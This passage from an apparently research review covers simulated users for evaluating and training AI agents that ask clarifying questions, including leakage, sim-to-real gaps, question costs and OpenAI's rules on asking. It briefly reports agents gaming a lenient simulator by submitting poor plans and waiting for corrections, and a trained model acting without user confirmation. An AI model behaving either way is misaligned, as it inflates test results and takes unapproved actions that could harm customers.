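Other designs restrict what a question can reveal. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) divides the hidden information into units, each with its own trigger keywords. The simulator releases a unit only when a question matches it, and the model gets no credit for asking about the same unit twice. The simulator in *AskToAct* (2025) doesn't answer several questions at once. The one in *MultiVerse* (2026) doesn't supply facts the agent should look up itself.

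*Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) uses an even stricter simulator. It stores a clarifying question with a reply, and gives that reply only if the assistant's question means the same as the stored one. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant". This makes leaks unlikely, but it also penalises good questions that differ from the stored one.

The rules for simulated users also depend on the task. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, the simulated math user has the reference answer and may point out a wrong step but must not hint at the answer. The simulated coding user has the full specification and may answer questions about it but must not paste it into the conversation.

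Simulators don't always follow their rules. *MultiVerse* cites an earlier finding that the simulator in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, made errors in 40 to 47% of conversations. The rate was still 16% in a newer set of tasks that limited what the simulated user could do.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) used a language model to check 667 of its simulator's answers to each of two assistants. The simulator rarely revealed a detail on a topic the assistant hadn't raised. Its instructions allowed it to reveal only one hidden detail at a time, but 31% of its answers to one assistant and 20% to the other revealed at least two. The assistants usually named a topic without naming the exact detail they needed, so some of their success may have come from answers that gave more than they asked for.

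Training a simulator to be more human-like can make it worse at keeping secrets. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that this happened in role-played conversations when they trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning, and that adding written criticism of each attempt helped prevent it.

### Why simulated users are easier to deal with

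Even a simulator that leaks nothing can make a model look better than it is. Simulated users typically answer every question, know exactly what they want, state it fully and never get tired of being asked. Some prompts encourage this behavior. In one prompt for programming tasks, Kong and colleagues instruct the simulated user to provide "complete and accurate information" and to show appreciation for good questions.

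*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 airline and shopping tasks from τ-bench. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. Simulators also tended to give more details at once, which leaves an agent less to ask about. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, where a person would write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah."

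The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. It may do even worse with real customers, because the people in the study were role-playing from written instructions that described what they wanted.

GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, so not every simulator was more certain than people. When Zhou and colleagues prompted GPT-5 mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

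The choice of simulator can change a test result substantially. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept the same agent and changed only the model playing the user. The agent completed 67% of τ-bench's shopping tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Seshadri and colleagues then gave 18 of the tasks to people. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded 39% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had failed all five simulated runs, it succeeded 31% of the time. Some of the rise from 0% to 31% is probably chance, since tasks chosen because the agent failed them five times will tend to go better on any new attempt. The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to attribute to chance, though each level of difficulty had only three tasks.

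A single simulator also can't represent every kind of user. The agent succeeded 51% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39% with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

### People and simulators in Ask2Decide

Tang and colleagues studied how people would play the operator in Ask2Decide, the planning benchmark in which the operator knows some facts that the agent doesn't. Nineteen people completed 79 sessions on 22 tasks. They saw the hidden facts as notes, answered the agent's questions in their own words, and accepted or rejected its plans. They didn't need to be experts because the app could show them whether a plan would work.

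When an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. In the delivery example, such a reply might say that the plan won't work but not mention that vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00. An uncalibrated simulator, prompted with only the notes and the rules for answering, left out the correcting fact in 7% of its replies to wrong plans. With that simulator, an agent can submit a poor plan and wait for the correction instead of asking questions.

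Overall, though, people's replies revealed slightly more notes on average than the simulator's (1.36 compared with 1.24), despite being about a third shorter. The agent's first plan was impossible to carry out in 33% of sessions with people and 48% with the simulator. After up to two revisions, these figures fell to 8% and 6%. The simulator therefore seems to have made it harder to get the first plan right but easier to fix a wrong one.

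Tang and colleagues used these sessions to calibrate a second simulator, CalOp. It produces each reply in three steps:

1. A program randomly chooses how the operator will behave, based on how often nine of the participants did each thing. It decides, for example, whether to correct a wrong plan or just reject it, how many facts to reveal, and how long the reply should be.
2. A language model selects the notes that the agent's message asks about. If the program has chosen to reject a plan, the model picks a note that the plan violates.
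3. The model then writes the reply at the chosen length, using real replies from other tasks as examples of style.

The first step probably matters most, because a language model, which tends to be helpful, no longer decides whether to withhold a fact. CalOp left out the correcting fact in 48% of replies after a wrong plan. Across 11 measures, its average difference from people was 0.213, compared with 0.395 for the uncalibrated simulator. This comparison includes the nine people whose behavior CalOp copies, so the match might be worse with new people.

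CalOp's answers were wrong or invented 1.1% of the time. A scripted agent that asked about every note found the best plan in 21 of 22 tasks. In the other task, CalOp mentioned a football match but didn't say that the match made someone unavailable.

More realistic replies had little clear effect on the final plans. The plans were scored by loss, where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is an impossible one. The average loss was 0.100 with CalOp, 0.117 with people and 0.085 with the uncalibrated simulator, and the margins of error overlapped. Tang and colleagues used CalOp only to test existing models, so it is not known whether an agent trained with it would ask people better questions.

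### Training with users who say less

If people reveal less than simulated users do, an obvious remedy is to train with simulated users who reveal less. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not Every User Says It All*. They hid each sentence of the simulated user's replies from the agent with a probability of 0, 20 or 40%, putting an "inaudible" marker in its place.

In one example, a simulated customer asks to return a water bottle, gives the order number and requests a refund to the original credit card. The agent receives the message without the order number. The customer doesn't know anything is missing, like a person who thinks they have been clear.

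Bao and colleagues trained two small models on customer-service and booking tasks, then tested them with complete and incomplete replies. The table shows the share of booking tasks that the larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, completed. It includes results for STAGPO, the researchers' own training method.

| Training | Tested with complete replies | Tested with 40% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 69.0% |
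| GRPO, complete replies | 85.5% | 74.6% |
| GRPO, 40% hidden | 85.9% | 74.8% |
| STAGPO, complete replies | 88.1% | 80.8% |
| STAGPO, 40% hidden | 87.1% | 81.5% |

With GRPO, training on incomplete replies made almost no difference. It may even have hurt performance on the customer-service tasks. When tested with complete replies, the model trained on incomplete replies succeeded 47.1% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the model trained on complete replies.

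Asking more often didn't help either. With a prompt warning that replies might be incomplete, the agent asked five times as often after a sentence was hidden, but its success rate changed by less than two percentage points.

Asking one question at the right moment was more useful than asking after every hidden sentence. Bao and colleagues returned to 150 points in the conversations where the agent seemed to have missed a needed detail. Restoring the hidden text improved the average result by 11 percentage points. Asking the user once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain, while asking after every hidden sentence recovered only 12%. However, 45 of the 150 points later turned out to be mislabeled, and on the other 105 a single question recovered 25%.

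STAGPO makes the agent write down what the task requires, what is missing and how it is trying to fill the gap. Training then compares attempts that reached the same situation. If two attempts lack the booking date, the one that asks for it can earn more credit than the one that books without it.

Most of STAGPO's improvement came from the method itself rather than from training with a simulated user who gave incomplete replies. With 40% of sentences hidden, the larger model scored 81.5% after training on incomplete replies and 80.8% after training on complete ones. The gap was wider for the smaller model, at 76.8% and 72.9%, but repeated runs of the same set-up in this study could differ by up to six points.

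As a side effect, training with complete replies made the model more likely to act without confirmation on the customer-service tasks. When the simulated user's "yes" was hidden, the untrained 4B model asked for confirmation again 74% of the time. After training, it went ahead without confirmation 78% of the time. An agent that does this could easily cancel an order the customer wanted to keep.

Bao and colleagues tested their agents with simulated users rather than people. These users were less forthcoming in only one way. They still knew exactly what they wanted, and a marker showed where something was missing, whereas a person who forgets to mention a fact leaves no marker.

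### Simulators trained on real conversations

Another approach is to train the simulator on messages from real users. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on the user messages in WildChat. They then trained one assistant with this simulator and another with the same model prompted to play a user, keeping everything else the same.

In one study, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side and chose the better reply at each turn. They preferred the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator in 58% of comparisons with an untrained assistant, and in 57% of comparisons with an assistant trained with a role-playing model. They preferred the role-play-trained assistant to the untrained one 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. A bigger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant in automated tests, but a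 bigger role-playing model didn't clearly help.

Training with a prompted user simulator can work. CollabLLM was also trained this way, and people rated its documents higher than the original model's. The two projects used different rewards and models, so the simulator probably isn't the only thing that matters.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) trained simulators to assess each reply privately before responding. The assessment includes a thought, a reaction and a rating from 1 to 5. People who are unhappy with an answer often rephrase their request instead of complaining, so their next message may not reveal what they thought. WildChat conversations don't include users' thoughts, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them, and the simulators learned to imitate these guesses along with the users' real messages.

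Naous and colleagues compared these simulators with prompted ones and with ones fine-tuned only on users' messages. One test measured how closely the statistics of a simulator's wording matched those of real users, with 1 as a perfect match. The medium-sized simulator scored 0.86 with private assessments, 0.77 when fine-tuned only on messages, and 0.51 with prompting alone. For the largest simulator, the assessments did not improve on fine-tuning with messages alone.

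The ratings correlated moderately with people's ratings of the same 909 conversations, at 0.38 to 0.40, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for the prompted simulators.

Naous and colleagues then trained a small assistant with different simulators and tested it on WildBench, which checks replies to real users' requests against a list of requirements. Before this training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements. Training raised this to 39.8% with a prompted simulator and a separate judge, 40.6% with an ordinary fine-tuned simulator and the same judge, and 41.4% with the new simulator's own ratings as the reward.

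Most of the improvement therefore came from training with any simulator at all. The private ratings had a clearer advantage in computation, which they cut by more than half by removing the need for a separate judge. WildBench tests a single reply to a fixed conversation, so the result doesn't show whether people would prefer the assistant or whether it would ask better clarifying questions.

### Changing the simulator

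Suh and colleagues also tested their assistants with simulators not used in training. Language models scored the conversations, and the table gives the results out of 100.

| Simulator used in the test | Untrained assistant | Trained by role-play | Trained with the fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned on other conversations | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |

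Training with a role-playing simulator raised an assistant's score by 20 points with that simulator, but by only 12 with either of the two fine-tuned simulators. An assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator gained 20 to 22 points with all three. Gains can therefore largely carry over to other simulators, depending on which one the assistant trained with. But people did not prefer the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator, despite its 12-point gain with the others, so improving with a second simulator does not prove that an assistant will do better with people.

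Bao and colleagues trained one agent with a 20-billion-parameter user simulator and another with a 120-billion-parameter simulator from the same family. After four rounds of training, each agent outperformed the other when tested with the simulator it had trained with, by 3.9 and 8.8 percentage points. After eight rounds this pattern had disappeared, and both differences were within the normal variation between tests.

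Fine-tuning on chat logs doesn't produce a good simulator for every task. UserLM-8B, which also learned from WildChat, scored 62.0 for similarity to people in a study by Zhou and colleagues, well below the best prompted model. It had trouble following the instructions for its role and sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the same agents still perform best.

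## What questions cost users, and the alternatives to asking

The basic rule for when to ask subtracts a penalty for each question, and researchers usually just pick a figure for it. They can't get a realistic figure from simulated users, who answer the tenth question as readily as the first. Two studies from late 2026 used people instead. One recorded what people did after answering clarifying questions, and the other had people judge which conversations were more tiring.

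### What people do after answering questions

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a smart lock, an apartment or a car. Each scenario listed three requirements. The lock, for example, had to have a keypad, be installed within a week, and let a neighbor in to feed the cat. For each requirement, the scenario left a related preference open, such as whether to install the lock oneself or hire someone.

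Half of the participants got a recommendation immediately. The other half first answered two clarifying questions, each with two options, and got a recommendation that matched their choices. When participants weren't asked about a preference, a program picked an option at random.

Each participant saw three recommendations of about 200 words, two of which broke a requirement. For example, someone who chose to install the lock themselves might be recommended a suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the recommendation with them.

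| Measure | No questions | Two questions | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reading the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged: correct | 61% | 76% | Yes |
| Accepted unchanged: wrong | 39% | 52% | Yes |
| Described the mistake in a written request | 38% | 30% | No |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 40% | No |
| Felt the assistant understood what mattered (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 | Yes |
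| Satisfaction (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 | Yes |
| Usefulness of the recommendation (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 5.6 | No |
| Need to double-check (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 | Yes |

People who answered questions felt better understood and more satisfied, though the difference in satisfaction was only just statistically significant. They didn't rate the recommendations as significantly more useful or trust the assistant significantly more, although 81% of them agreed that the questions had made them trust the final response more.

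They also accepted recommendations more often, by 15 percentage points for correct ones and 13 for wrong ones, so they were about as good as the other participants at telling the two apart. Some of the rise makes sense because they got the options they had chosen, and requests to change something as a matter of taste fell from 19% to 11%. But a better fit doesn't justify accepting wrong recommendations, such as a lock that arrives a week late.

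The overall drop in noticing mistakes could be chance, but there is better evidence within the group that answered questions. When the mistake was in the part of the recommendation that a question had covered, people described it in 23% of their written requests or acceptances, with every acceptance counted as a miss. When it was in the other part, they described it in 37%, almost the same as people who had answered no questions. People therefore seem to have checked less carefully mainly on the topics the assistant had raised.

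Zheng and colleagues suggest two explanations. When people answer a question and see their answer reflected in the reply, they have evidence of common ground, so they may treat that part of the task as settled. Alternatively, a paragraph may look right simply because it matches a choice they have just made. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because every answered question led to a matching paragraph. If the second is correct, an assistant that remembers a user's preferences could have the same effect without asking.

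At these rates, people would accept 52 of every 100 wrong answers after questions, compared with 39 without. Questions would have to cut the number of wrong answers by a quarter just to keep people from accepting more of them. Clarification cut GPT-3's wrong answers by a little over a fifth in Zhang and Choi's tests, and Claude Opus 4.8's by two-thirds on database requests. Good questions can therefore easily make up for the lost scrutiny, but people may accept more wrong answers if the questions are mediocre.

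Participants found that answering took little extra effort (2.8 out of 7) and rated the usefulness of the questions at about 8 out of 10. But the researchers had chosen the best of three drafts for each question, and participants only had to choose between two options. Participants also didn't have to use the lock they chose, and people spending their own money might check more carefully.

### Pointless questions and long ones

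Counting questions treats a necessary one and a pointless one as equal. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, add two surcharges:

cost of a question = 1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

Here r is how easy the message is to read, from 0 to 20, and v is how valuable the answer is likely to be, from 0 to 10. A language model gives both scores without seeing the user's reply. A question gets a high v only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. Identity checks and other exchanges that company policy requires don't count against the agent.

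Suppose a dog owner asks what dose to give their dog. "How much does she weigh?" might score 20 and 10, for a cost of 1. "Can you confirm that you have a dog?" is just as easy to read but has no value, so its cost is 2. A rambling, jargon-filled version of that question could have a cost of nearly 3.

To check the formula against human judgment, two professional annotators compared 120 pairs of customer-service transcripts without knowing their scores. In 60 pairs, the two conversations had the same number of questions and similar lengths, but their scores differed by at least 0.5. Excluding ties, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

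Nearly all of that agreement came from the value score. On its own, it matched the annotators' judgments of which conversation was more tiring 73.6% of the time, compared with about 57% for either the readability score or the number of words in the questions. This suggests that a long question the agent needs to ask bothers people less than a short one it could have answered itself.

In the other 60 pairs, where the number of questions differed, the annotators found the questions more burdensome in the conversation with more of them 90.8% of the time, but they found that conversation more tiring overall only 62.5% of the time. An agent that asks nothing and then gets the order wrong can also be tiring.

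The annotators read the conversations but didn't have to answer the questions. The users in the transcripts were simulated, and 60 pairs leave a wide margin of error. Someone interrupted while doing other work might mind even a well-chosen question.

### Limiting the number of questions

Zhang and colleagues then capped how many questions agents could ask in four kinds of customer-service and shopping tasks. Without a cap, the eight models averaged 2.84 questions per session and a task score of 49.4 out of 100.

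| Most questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost from the task score | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The paper's headline figure is that capped agents keep 86 to 94% of their uncapped score. This understates the effect of the caps, because agents that never ask already earn roughly 70% of that score. The last column is a fairer measure, and it shows that a limit of one question loses half of the gain from asking.

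The questions cut by a cap of three raised the task score by 1.8 points per unit of user attention, about half the average for all questions. A cap would therefore suit only users who would give up more than about two points to save one unit of attention.

Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden on users by only 16%, much less than a cap on questions did. A version of the value-of-information rule didn't reduce it at all, probably because the models were bad at estimating what they would learn by asking.

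The number of questions a model asks is a poor guide to how useful they are. On telecom support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points over never asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. When each unit of burden on the user was weighted as three points, the three most efficient models did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

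A cap on questions can also hide how little agents learn by asking. In the shopping tasks, the simulated customer had an average of 7.1 requirements that the opening request left out, such as package size or a price limit. Even without a cap, agents discovered only 31.1% of these requirements, so they needed to ask better questions, and perhaps more of them.

### One request and six ways to handle it

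Asking is only one way to deal with an unclear request. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* gives the example of a user asking an assistant with a film database to "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget may apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. In SQL, the two readings differ by one pair of brackets, which few users would spot.

| Approach | What the assistant does | How it can fail |
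|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | Asks whether the budget applies to both genres | The user has to reply before seeing any films |
| Stated assumption | Lists films of both genres with that budget, and says so | The user overlooks the note |
| Several readings | Gives two labelled lists | The lists are long, or a reading is one nobody would intend |
| Cheap draft | Shows the first five films and invites corrections | All five happen to fit both readings |
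| Looking it up | Runs both queries and compares the results | The database doesn't record what the user meant |
| Remembered preference | Applies the budget as the user wanted last time | The user wants something else today |

For this request, the assistant should first run both queries, which is quick and doesn't change the database. If every horror film in the database has a 20M budget, the results are identical and the assistant doesn't need to ask. Otherwise, the results differ only in the horror films with other budgets. In one reply, the assistant can list the films that fit both readings, followed by the remaining horror films under their own heading, which the user can ignore.

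If thousands of horror films have other budgets, stating the assumption is better: "I applied the budget to both genres. There are also 3,200 horror films with other budgets." If the user wants to delete the films rather than see them, asking is best because a mistake would be hard to undo.

Stating an assumption helps only if the user reads it and notices when it is wrong. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who had answered no questions kept 57% of the paragraphs that broke a requirement, even with the requirement on the screen. Users should catch more mistakes when the assistant points out its assumption, particularly if the note comes first and is in plain words rather than in the SQL.

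Drafts suit requests where people recognise what they want when they see it. The builders in the Minecraft study used them when they placed a block and asked "like that?" A plan is a draft that takes even less work, since the model writes it before doing the task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking can show its plan at the start so that the user can redirect it while it is still working. But a draft has to address the part that is unclear. For a request to help with a Valentine's Day card to a husband, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) counts a generic love letter as a violation, because the card needs something only the user knows about him.

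That card also shows the limits of looking things up. An agent can find out when a shop closes or which order a customer placed, but no search will reveal which holiday the couple remember most fondly. Agents can confuse the two kinds of fact. As Zhang and colleagues point out, finding a larger size in stock doesn't mean the customer wants it.

### Remembering what the user has said

Zhang and colleagues tested a memory that lasts for one session. It stores every user message word for word, and the model can't rewrite these messages. It also keeps a separate summary of what the agent has found with its tools. Before the agent asks a question, a second call to the same model checks the question against this memory and either approves it, replaces it with a better one, or blocks it because the agent already has the answer or can look it up.

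At the same cap, this check cut the demand on users' attention by another 13% and lowered the task score by less than a point. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. Without the memory, the check removed good and bad questions alike, and the agents did slightly worse than agents with no check that took up the same amount of attention.

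The memory failed in the shopping tasks, where the check treated options listed on product pages as choices the customer had already made and so blocked questions the agent needed to ask. Making the model give a grounded reason for each block raised the task score by 5.2 points on three models, but didn't help with retail support.

Memory that lasts for months can also mislead a model, because people change their minds or ask on someone else's behalf. A user whose stored notes mention the San Francisco Giants might ask for "the Giants roster" on behalf of a nephew who follows the New York football team. If the model names the team in its reply, the user can easily correct the mistake.

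### Training a model to list the readings

A model needs training to list the possible interpretations of a request well. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* uses a reinforcement learning method called IntentRL to teach this to a small model, Qwen3 4B. Training requires a set of valid answers for each request, but no written interpretations or clarifying questions.

For an ambiguous request, the reward is the share of the stored answers that the model found. For a clear request, it is the share of the model's answers that are right, so a correct answer with one unnecessary alternative earns half a point. Extra interpretations of an ambiguous request don't lower the reward, and the training used three ambiguous requests for every clear one.

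The table compares IntentRL with prompting and with supervised fine-tuning. The passage questions are from Abg-CoQA, and the database requests are from Ambrosia, the source of the film example.

| Method | Passages: found every reading | Passages: right answers, clear questions | Databases: found every reading | Databases: right answers, clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, 4B model | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
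| Prompt, 235B model | 45.5% | 42.1% | 18.3% | 57.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 4B model | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| IntentRL, 4B model | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

IntentRL found every reading of a request more often than a prompted model nearly 60 times its size. In a second database test that it hadn't trained on, it found every reading for 49.1% of requests, compared with 9.1% for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

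But about three in five of the model's answers to clear questions about passages didn't match the stored answer, the same as before training, so the penalty for unnecessary readings apparently had no effect there. The paper argues that when safety is at stake, giving too many readings is better than making one silent mistake. That is reasonable for a drug dose, but someone who asks a clear question about a story has to read through alternatives they never had in mind, which burdens them much as an unnecessary clarifying question would.

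IntentRL's answers were also closer to the stored ones than those of ACT, the method that trains models to choose between answering and asking. IntentRL scored 83.0 out of 100 and ACT scored 75.1. The difference is hard to attribute to the listing, because ACT used Zephyr, an older model.

Three annotators judged whether each reading explained the answer paired with it, for 30 ambiguous requests from each dataset, and about nine in ten readings did. A pair could pass even if the answer was wrong, and nobody measured how quickly users could find the reading they meant. Some readings were useless for finding it, such as "The question is ambiguous", paired with the answer "Unknown". Others were valid but were paired with an answer about the wrong person or a query that didn't follow the reading.

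A list is also limited to what the model knows. Tang and colleagues found that even strong models can give only some of the valid answers to an ambiguous question. A list that looks complete could mislead a user whose interpretation is missing, so it should end by inviting other interpretations.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI tells its models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the inconvenience of a question. The model should first look for missing information in the conversation, in files or on the web. If it can't find what it needs, it should usually attempt the task and say what information would improve the result, unless a wrong guess would do too much harm or the request is too unclear to attempt. Where possible, it should ask and start work at the same time.

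In the examples, the model should not ask trivial questions. In the Rochester example, asking which Rochester the user means counts as a violation. When a developer wants Python code translated to JavaScript, with only the code returned, the model shouldn't ask where the code will run, but it can state its assumption in a code comment. If a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, however, the model must ask for the medication's name, and guessing ibuprofen is a violation.

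Context can override these defaults. The rules for agents are stricter, and neither users nor developers can switch them off. An agent must have an agreed scope that covers what it may do, what it may spend and when it must pause. In one example, a user tells the assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. The assistant replies with one message listing its assumptions, including non-stop flights and a $4,000 limit, and asks whether to go ahead.

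Within that scope, the agent should announce steps the task clearly requires but needn't wait for approval. It should get confirmation before doing anything the request doesn't clearly imply. It should prefer reversible actions, such as archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI likewise expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while controlling the effects of their actions.

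OpenAI warns that asking for confirmation of trivial steps could train people to approve everything automatically. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest that people can become less careful after only two questions, even good ones. For example, a traveller who has just approved a list of assumptions may not look closely at the hotel booking that follows.

These rules are from October 2025. OpenAI has since revised the document, and its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 changes don't mention these rules, although both revisions also included smaller edits. Developers are also building questions into their products. Zheng and colleagues cite documentation for OpenAI's deep research tool and Anthropic's kit for building agents as signs that assistants are starting to ask before they answer.

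It is less clear how closely models follow the rules on asking. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. They gave no separate figure for clarifying questions, and each of the 225 clauses tested had only two or three prompts. The public test also leaves out agents, where a model that fails to pause can do the most damage.
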